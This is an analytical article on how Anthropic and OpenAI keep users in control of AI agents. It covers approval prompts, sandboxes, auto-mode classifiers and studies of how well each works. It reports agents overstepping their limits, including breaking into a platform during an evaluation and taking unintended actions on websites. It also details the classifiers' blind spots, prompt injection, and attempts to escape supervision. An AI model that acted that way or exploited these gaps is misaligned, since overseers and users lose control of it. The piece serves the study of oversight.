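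But OpenAI has only part of the team. It doesn't have Cherny, most of the engineers, or the researchers who adapt Claude to the product. The recruits also arrived about three weeks apart and do different jobs. They have a former employer in common, but analysts who changed firms as a team could also continue nearly the same work with the same people. If Morris has also joined, he could help with OpenAI's desktop app, but OpenAI would still have only part of the team.

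A group can also bring its old assumptions. Several people who succeeded with Claude Code may push OpenAI to copy it when OpenAI's users need something else, and they may outvote colleagues who know those users better. The research on team moves measured whether the newcomers kept performing, so it offers little evidence about their effect on existing staff.

OpenAI's next releases won't show how much Wu contributed either. The company planned the shared usage allowance and the merger of Chat and Work before she joined, so if those changes succeed, most of the credit belongs to people who were already there. Her influence would be easier to see in the products OpenAI starts or drops in 2027, particularly those for businesses, but outsiders would still need someone at the company to explain who made the decision.

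## What it can mean to keep users in control

Wu's two November posts are hard to reconcile. In her farewell to Anthropic on the 3rd, she recalled that people at first approved Claude Code's actions by hand, and wrote that the default was now to trust Claude's judgement and auto-approve, which she counted as progress. The next day she wrote that at OpenAI she wanted to work on agents that leave people in control.

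Auto-approval was a recent change, and Wu had some part in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch on 7 August and thanked her, Boris Cherny and others. On 22 October, Anthropic said most of its other apps would follow the next week, which was Wu's last at the company.

Her posts contradict each other only if control means approving every action. It can also mean setting limits before the agent starts, having an automatic check stop risky actions, or being able to inspect, interrupt and undo the work. Anthropic and OpenAI combine all of these in different proportions, which determine how often users make decisions themselves.

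### Approving each action

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as deliberately cautious. OpenAI used the same idea for its earlier ChatGPT Agent. Ynet's *Your own AI personal assistant?* reported the company's assurance that users remained in control because the agent needed approval before any significant action.

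A good approval prompt lets someone with information the agent lacks make the decision before any harm is possible. For example, an agent about to email a customer may have no record that the customer called an hour ago, furious. The person who took the call knows this and can reject the email without any technical skill.

Approval prompts work badly when there are a lot of them, because people get tired and start clicking yes. They also work badly when people can't judge what they are approving. A command that deletes temporary files can look much like one that deletes the project. Someone can also approve forty sensible steps without having agreed to the result.

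Claude Code's plan mode replaces some of those small decisions with a larger one. The agent reads files and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. The user can then review each edit or let auto mode take over. Most people will find a plan in plain English easier to judge than a series of commands, but the agent writes it before running into complications, so it may not cover what the agent ends up doing.

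ChatGPT shows an approval card when an agent tries to act in a connected app such as email. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the choices can include refusing, allowing the action once, allowing all low-risk actions from then on, or always allowing supported actions through that account. The last two also change a setting for future actions, so someone hurrying to send one email may not realise that they have allowed the agent to send later ones without asking.

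### Setting limits in advance

The second kind of control takes effect before the agent acts. Permission rules determine which actions need approval, while a sandbox still applies once an action is running. Suppose a programmer lets an agent run a project's tests without asking for approval, and someone has hidden a line in the tests that uploads private files. The permission rule would let the tests run, but a sandbox without network access would stop the upload.

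Anthropic gives Claude Code users six permission modes, which set the starting point for a session:

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user gets a prompt before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits and simple file commands inside the project folder go ahead, and most other actions bring up a prompt |
| Plan | The agent can explore, but edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
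| Auto | A second AI model reviews actions in place of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs immediately, with no review |

Users can also add their own rules. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule keeps a prompt that auto mode would have removed. A programmer can therefore leave auto mode on and still be asked to approve every upload of code to the team's shared copy.

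Codex relies more heavily on the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains OpenAI's arrangement. In the default mode, Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run commands within those limits, but it has no network access. It must ask permission to go beyond these limits. Full Access mode removes them, although OpenAI also trains the model to follow its policies.

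Limits suit people who know beforehand what they never want to happen. They can decide once, when they aren't in the middle of a task, and persuasion can't change a fixed rule. If a sandbox has no route to the internet, even a very persuasive malicious web page can't make the agent send a file from it over the internet.

But the person has to foresee the problem. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and the natural response is to write a broad exception. Permission to run any Python program is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes also complains that sandboxes need configuring for each new ability and that network access weakens their isolation. Programmers will put up with some of this, but few people will configure a sandbox before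 asking ChatGPT to sort their email.

Limits on what an agent does can also fail to cover what it reads. An agent that asks before sending each email may already have read years of the user's messages. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objected to OpenAI's claim about an earlier agent that "you're always in control". The campaign group worried that such tools would create new collections of personal data, share data on an unprecedented scale and store it where people could not reach it.

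### Letting an automatic check decide

Wu's farewell post seems to describe auto mode, where a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews what the agent is about to do. Wu wrote of trusting Claude's judgement, which is accurate in a slightly unusual sense, because one Claude model normally checks another's work.

A programmer might ask Claude Code to repair a login page and then "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). Claude Code first checks each action against the programmer's own rules. If no rule settles the matter, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, but sends most shell commands and anything that uses the network to the classifier. The repair might therefore need little or no review, but the classifier would review the command to delete the branches.

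Hughes gives a request like this as an example of what the classifier should block. The programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine, while the agent was about to delete shared ones. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

Claude Code sends the classifier only the user's messages, the agent's proposed and earlier actions (apart from simple lookups), and the project's file of standing instructions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, because a fluent model could write a convincing argument that a dangerous action was safe. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there to hijack the agent, a technique called prompt injection. This keeps the planted instructions from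 misleading the classifier directly. A separate scan looks for such attacks before the agent reads the material.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but this made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour. Giving it only the actions made it stricter, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested. If the agent deletes, say, "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the version Anthropic chose still can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

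The check Hughes describes has two stages. A quick yes-or-no pass leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower review with written reasoning. The agent gets a reason for each blocked action and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the check fails to give a verdict, the action doesn't run.

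People can partly steer the classifier through ordinary conversation. If the programmer writes "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload the code until the programmer lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has gone. Permission has to be more specific than a ban. To let the agent overwrite shared history, the programmer has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. But a ban exists only in the conversation, and the message containing it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

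Agents can also hand work to other agents, which makes consent harder to trace. The second agent receives its orders from the first, so a classifier that checked only the second agent would mistake those orders for the user's own. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the first agent passes it on, then the second agent's actions, and finally its report. The classifier also blocks some attempts to escape supervision, such as starting another agent with approvals switched off.

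OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, only checks actions that would reach outside the sandbox. A separate Codex agent considers the user's intent, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely harm. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. If it refuses, it explains why, and Codex can try another approach. OpenAI stops the session after repeated refusals.

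Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to make 720 decisions instead of three.

The two designs can treat the same mistake differently. If Codex deletes the wrong file inside the folder it may edit, Auto-review doesn't check the deletion. Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier even when they affect only the project folder, and by default the classifier blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. But Codex's sandbox still limits the damage if Auto-review makes a bad decision about another action. Claude Code users can get similar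 protection by combining auto mode with a sandbox.

An automatic check is most useful during long jobs, when nobody would read the five-hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. But it can be wrong, and OpenAI's researchers warn that people have found ways to mislead theirs. It also screens mainly for danger, so it can let through a safe action that the user didn't want. Auto mode makes such actions a little more likely because it encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions.

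### Reviewing, stopping and undoing

Programmers could review and undo work easily long before AI agents existed. Version control records each saved state of a project, shows exactly which lines changed and can restore an earlier state. This is why Anthropic's accept-edits and auto modes both let the agent change project files without asking. The programmer can wait for the finished repair, test it and discard it if it's bad. For this kind of work, reviewing the result may give a person more control than approving each step, because they can see whether the parts fit together.

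Very little office work is so easy to reverse. A recipient may read an email within seconds, and a bank may not be able to recall a payment. Stopping the agent halfway can also come too late. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, warns that the stop button for its agent, Work, is not guaranteed to interrupt an action, and that users should consider an action done once it has reached an outside system.

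OpenAI notes that changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app. To end the app's access, a user has to disconnect the account and may also have to unlink it with the other company.

Users can also undo a mistake only if they notice it. A wrong reply will probably draw a complaint, but if the agent archives a message by mistake, there is no sign of the error until someone asks why the message wasn't answered.

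### One inbox under four arrangements

The office manager of a small building firm might ask an agent to clear her inbox, answer what it can, pay the timber supplier's invoice and get rid of old files. A real product would mix the four kinds of control, but separating them makes it easier to see who decides what.

| Step | Approving each action | Limits in advance | Automatic check | Review afterwards |
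|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive unimportant messages | She approves each batch | She permits archiving, and the agent chooses the messages | The agent chooses, and the check will probably let it continue | The agent chooses, and she restores anything she misses |
| Reply to messages | She approves each reply | She permits drafts only, and sends them herself | The agent writes, and the check passes or blocks each reply | The agent sends them, and she reads them later |
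| Pay the invoice | She approves the payment | She forbids payments, and pays it herself | The check decides whether her request covers this payment | The agent pays, and she tries to recover the money if it was wrong |
| Delete old files | She approves each deletion | She permits deletion in one folder, and the agent chooses within it | The check decides whether she was specific enough | The agent deletes them, and she relies on a backup |

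The invoice is the hardest step. Suppose the email is a fake, with the supplier's name, the right amount and a criminal's bank details. An approval card might show her only the name and the amount, both correct. A ban on payments would protect her, but she would have to pay invoices by hand again. A rule that permits payments only to accounts the firm has paid before would be better, if her bank or accounting software offers one.

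A check designed like Claude Code's could allow or block the payment, depending on how strictly it interpreted her request. She did ask the agent to pay the supplier, which looks like consent, but a strict reading would block the payment because she never named that account. The classifier would not receive the email, so it couldn't detect that the account number came from there. The scan for prompt injection might not help either, since a well-made fake invoice contains no strange instructions to an AI.

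"Old files" is vague. She may mean drafts from finished jobs, while the oldest files the agent finds on the drive are the firm's insurance records. Under Claude Code's standard of consent, she would need to say which files the agent could delete. Listing thousands of them would be annoying, but she could quickly name a folder, which would also make her think about what's in it.

ChatGPT's settings for connected apps combine several columns of the table. On "Always ask", the agent needs her approval even to read the inbox. "Allow read actions" lets it read but not change anything without her approval. "Allow low-risk actions" lets OpenAI's system decide which actions are low-risk, and "Allow all actions", where available, removes the extra prompts. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include three of her four steps: sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. On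 the low-risk setting, ChatGPT may ask her about these steps or may refuse to do them, which keeps her safe but also makes the decision for her.

### Agents that start work by themselves

In the inbox example, the manager at least knew the agent was working. Dots make approval more awkward because they keep working between conversations. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks, and quotes Sam Altman comparing a dot to a helper that "always has your back". If a dot finds a cheap fare at three in the morning that expires at six, it can buy the ticket without approval or wait for the user to wake up and risk losing the fare.

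OpenAI's main answer is that the owner should decide such things in advance. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that owners choose which apps to connect, give their dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own. Owners can also write their preferences as Custom Rules. A separate check runs before a dot acts, and each dot has a protected workspace. *Introducing dots* also lists action review and approvals under the heading "You're always in control", nearly the same words that Privacy International had questioned.

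Dots therefore have all the kinds of control that coding agents have, but more depends on the owner's rules. Someone who approves most things by hand gets little from an agent that can work all night. To get the cheap fare, an owner has to write a rule setting how much a dot may spend, on what, and perhaps for which dates. Most people have never written instructions like that for anybody. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, soon published *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*.

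OpenAI says it uses a similar mixture to run persistent agents such as OpenClaw internally, combining Codex's sandbox and automatic review with identities for the agents and monitoring of what they do. A company's security team can watch those records, but a dot's owner has to check them personally or trust OpenAI's security team.

According to secondhand accounts, Anthropic's Claude Duet has a simpler boundary, preparing work without being asked but requesting approval before it sends messages or changes files. If that is right, people can easily ignore a bad suggestion, and the manager would find her replies drafted but unsent. But this boundary doesn't cover reading, and an agent has to look through a good deal of someone's work before it can guess what to prepare.

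### What Wu has said about acting before being asked

Wu wanted agents to become more proactive well before she joined OpenAI. Most AI products wait for a request, but she told *TechCrunch* (2026) at Anthropic's developer conference in May that she thought the next big step was for them to understand a person's ongoing work and act before being asked. Her example was Claude noticing patterns in how someone works and setting up automations for them.

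Permission prompts don't fit this idea well. When the office manager asks for a clear inbox, an automatic check can compare each action with her request. If an agent notices that she forwards delivery notes to the site foreman and starts doing it for her, there is no request to compare its actions with. Her past behaviour suggests that she would approve, but she may have been reading each note first and holding back the ones that showed prices.

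The agent could offer the automation and wait for her to accept it. She would have to answer one question, but she would stay in control, and the agent would still be proactive in the sense that Wu described. Or it could start forwarding and tell her afterwards. The example doesn't make clear which approach Wu preferred, and the choice is one of the most important in designing such a product.

She also used email as an example when she told *TechCrunch* what agents are for. AI would take over routine work such as answering email, she said, and people should use the time for more creative work, not lose their jobs. Some versions of her OpenAI post also mention giving people more time. This helps explain why she would see fewer prompts as a gain, since an agent that needs constant supervision saves little time.

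Her general approach to products is consistent with this. In another account of the May interview, *Anthropic’s Cat Wu on Future AI*, she said her team designed mainly for "staying on the exponential", by which she meant assuming that AI would keep getting better. A team that assumes this will treat a permission prompt as a temporary support for a weak model and look for the moment to remove it. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI similarly want people to be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, but said in April that this was not yet possible.

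As models improve, users should need fewer prompts to guard against mistakes, but they may still need to be asked when there is a choice to make. A better model will make fewer mistakes with a delete command, but it could still pay the timber supplier when the manager has fallen out with them and wants to hold back the payment, unless she has told it or written this down somewhere.

Wu advises product managers to ask a model to examine its own mistakes, which Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* lists as an underrated skill. Yet Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from the auto mode classifier. The two practices are compatible because a product manager who asks an agent why it deleted a file can check the answer against what happened, whereas a bad explanation given beforehand could lead the classifier to allow the deletion.

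The same interview covered how Anthropic went from releasing features every few months to every few days. That speed suits users who want new abilities, but it makes it harder to keep track of what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic partly allowed for this by giving its largest customers extra time before it changed their default.

### What her promise leaves open

Wu presented auto-approval as progress, so she probably did not mean that people should approve each action. Otherwise, her one sentence about leaving people in control fits nearly every product described above. OpenAI could keep the promise with a prompt before every email, or with a dot that sends two hundred emails and lists them for the user in the morning.

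She did not say which actions should need consent. OpenAI's list of riskier actions for connected apps is a reasonable start, but it sorts them by type, and the same type of action can be trivial or serious. Sending "thanks, see you Thursday" to a colleague is trivial, but sending a quotation to a customer may commit the firm to a price. A system that asks for consent to both will irritate people. If it asks only before sending the quotation, the user has to rely on it to recognise quotations.

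She also didn't say who should choose the defaults. Anthropic didn't change the setting for anyone who had deliberately chosen a different mode, and auto mode users can switch back at any time. But people who had never touched the setting went from approving actions themselves to having software approve them, because Anthropic decided that was safer. It may well be safer, but those users didn't make the decision. For people who never change a default, whoever sets it has most of the control, and at OpenAI that could now include Wu.

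In a company account, the person using the agent may not be the person in charge of it. Wu promised control to people and their teams, but a worker and an employer can want opposite things. Anthropic lets administrators choose a starting mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee there could presumably still switch a session to manual approval, since the default is only the starting mode. But if an employer disables auto mode, employees can't turn it back on. Administrators can also add actions that the classifier must refuse even when an employee asks for them, and organisations can specify which code repositories and web domains it should trust.

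OpenAI gives employers similar powers. Members of a managed ChatGPT workspace can't choose to always allow an app's actions, and administrators can disable apps altogether. OpenAI recently gave the most senior administrators a page where they can set defaults for outside applications, see who has connected them and cut off access. But blocking an agent from acting in an app may not stop it from using information that ChatGPT copied from the app earlier.

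If the office manager's firm bans payments by agents, it gains control over its money by limiting what she can have her agent do. Most people would accept that. It is harder to justify an employer switching off prompts to save time and still blaming the worker when the agent sends something foolish from her account.

A colleague, rather than the user, may decide which actions need approval. Companies can build shared workspace agents in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change something require human approval by default, but the agent's builder can configure this. If someone in the finance department builds an agent to pay suppliers and removes the approval step, the office manager who runs it may never be asked to approve a payment.

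## Whether people stay in control of agents in practice

Programmers give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it, but they also interrupt it more often. Both trends appear in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that run on Claude. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, people did so in over 40 per cent. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), compared with around 9 per cent for experienced users.

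### Complacency or better-aimed supervision

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If people were just losing interest in the agent's work, interruptions would probably fall as auto-approval rose.

But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the increase may come from users interrupting actions they would once have refused at the prompt. New users can refuse an action there without it counting as an interruption, while users who have turned the prompts off can only interrupt. The Decoder made a similar point about the study, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting.

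Many interruptions also have little to do with control. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing context or a correction 32 per cent of the time. They interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent of cases, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns.

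The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start, since those who found the tool alarming probably stopped using it long before then.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) gives some support to Anthropic's view. It reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. An interruption rate captures only the watching, so a developer who plans carefully and checks the finished code could be well in control without ever interrupting. However, interviews can't show how often people do what they describe.

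Unlike its customers, Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as good news too, and it may well be. But more interruptions can mean better supervision and fewer can mean a better agent, so we can't learn much from either trend without knowing how often the agent was doing something the user didn't want.

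OpenAI has published nothing as detailed about how supervision changes with experience. But Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Following three agents closely is hard, so those users must rely more on checks and later review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues had already warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025) that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Sottiaux, now Wu's manager, was a co-author.

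### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August when it made auto mode the default. The figure in an earlier engineering post was 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

That doesn't follow from the approval rate alone, because most of the actions are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, also approves nearly everything it receives. It is more suggestive that users reject 39 per cent of plans. But they may reject plans because they prefer another approach, and judging that takes a different skill from spotting a dangerous command.

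Anthropic tested that skill directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

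The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose command could damage their company's database. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval. I doubt these problems account for the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but they make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate of how programmers behave at work.

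Many programmers' settings suggest they have largely stopped approving commands. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

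Besides trust, the reasons for this may include habit, fatigue and the need to keep working, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach and could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. Others described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked for, which a prompt would not catch if it appeared only when an agent tried to leave the workspace.

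Approval prompts can also leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, examined 290 reports of problems and found that faults in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports had both faults. Since people mostly report things that went wrong, these numbers don't measure how often approval works.

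### How often automatic checks fail

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how many harmful actions their checks let through. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Check | What it had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of Claude going too far | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
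| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of Codex going too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

The 17 per cent comes from the engineering post, where Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is the only row based on actions an agent tried to take in a real session. But it represents only nine of 52 actions, so even if the 52 were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent.

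In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. A more capable model might do better, but some of these requests would be unclear to a human colleague too.

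Artificial cases are easier to collect in large numbers, and the people who write them decide how hard they are. Auto-review's 0.7 per cent miss rate covers attacks that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded files. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8 per cent. Its researchers thought most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, so part of the increase comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

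Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Even this low rate matters because harmful actions are probably much rarer than harmless ones. If ten of every 10,000 actions were harmful, a check with these error rates would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Users never notice most of these, but when the check does return a decision to them, it will often concern a harmless action, and they may learn to approve those without scrutiny as well.

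Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These sessions are a better guide to daily work than the study with paid testers, but Anthropic didn't assign people to the two modes at random. Users who chose auto mode may have had different projects or been better at giving instructions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is among all sessions.

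Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, compared with 5.83 per cent of those on GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's check, Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded with permissions bypassed, so most of Anthropic's advantage came from the models. Auto-review made a large difference for OpenAI, since 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review and newer models.

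*Shall We Approve?*, an academic paper by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier. Agents still caused harm in roughly 15 to 21 per cent of tasks designed to provoke it.

So auto mode is probably safer than the approvals most people give, but it may not be safer than a careful person's. Anthropic's engineering post concedes that moving from careful manual approval to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

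### Finding mistakes in finished work

A user who lets the agent run can still check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

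Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the hidden defects, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones. Experience of delegating work to agents made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that people naturally learn to supervise agents by using them. With 36 participants, however, the study could have missed a modest effect.

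People improved during the session, from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Such feedback may be more useful than practice alone, but ordinary users don't get it when a mistake stays hidden.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the drop, but it fits the pattern among Anthropic's testers, who also became less careful as they saw more uneventful prompts.

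The participants who succeeded spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who failed. The successful participants spent some of that time repairing the defect after they found it, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have led the others to succeed.

The tasks were single functions with written requirements. Real projects are bigger, which makes defects harder to find, but programmers know their own projects and have colleagues who review the code. Office work often has no written requirements. If an agent summarises a contract and leaves out a clause, there's no test to run, and the reader has to know the contract well enough to notice the omission.

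Watching an agent live has different problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied how agents that operate websites through the screen, and people supervising them, dealt with dark patterns. These are page designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for paid extras. Supervision helped, mainly because people were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervisors had to switch between a panel with the agent's plan and another with its actions, and they missed things when the screen changed quickly. They concentrated so hard on the agent that they noticed fewer of the tricks on the page, and they felt less in control.

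### People who do not program

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but OpenAI's plans depend on people who aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, with 113 American adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

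One group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
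| Automatic review first | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The automatic reviewer in this experiment referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46 per cent of them. An automatic check that catches every unrequested action can therefore still let many through if it only asks the user to decide.

The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mostly because the rules decided so little in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already been careful. The difference between this group and the one with automatic review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

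This is a bad sign for dots, whose owners are supposed to write down what their agents may do. But Yan's four categories were very broad. A "never spend money" rule would have blocked the airport taxi the person needed, so "ask" was a sensible choice. A rule allowing up to $50 for travel might have worked better, but the experiment didn't offer one.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that approved everything, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. That explanation fits less well for the lounge pass, which 32 per cent of the same group approved. However, they weren't spending their own money, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

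Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, even though the groups blocked different amounts. A survey showing that OpenAI's users feel in control of their agents would therefore be very weak evidence that they are in control.

Yan's participants blocked a far larger share than Anthropic's paid testers did. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action, including the amount or the recipient, and made at most 18 decisions, while the testers saw commands in the middle of coding work. Because of these differences, the results don't show that non-programmers are better supervisors. The comparison does suggest that clearer and fewer prompts would help, and a product manager can change both.

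Users' inexperience can be another difficulty. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without getting any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a professional programmer, so an accountant may supervise an agent's accounts well, but ChatGPT's users will also ask for help with subjects they know nothing about.

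### From one team to ChatGPT's audience

Agents have gone beyond their instructions, including at the companies that make them. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude took initiative that employees hadn't intended. According to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Test settings differ from consumer products in their tasks, tools and often safeguards, so we can't estimate from these cases how often an agent in ChatGPT would do something similar.

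Even a low rate would matter if agents take many actions. If they take N actions, a share p of those is harmful, and a check misses a share m of the harmful ones, then roughly N × p × m harmful actions go through.

In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, or about 40 per session. Novices' prompts led to about five actions each, or 20 per session if novices also take four turns. The engineering post's 17 per cent can be used for m. Nobody has published a reliable value for p. OpenAI's Auto-review refused seven of 10,000 internal actions, but some were probably harmless, and it may have missed harmful ones. The table assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful.

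| Per week | Team of programmers | 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 (assumed) | 12 million |
| Sessions each | 10 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Actions per session | 40 | 20 |
| All actions (N) | 8,000 | 240 million |
| Harmful actions attempted, if p is 0.01% (assumed) | 0.8 | 24,000 |
| Harmful actions that go through, if m is 17% | 0.14 | about 4,100 |
| Harmless actions blocked, at 0.4% | 32 | about 960,000 |

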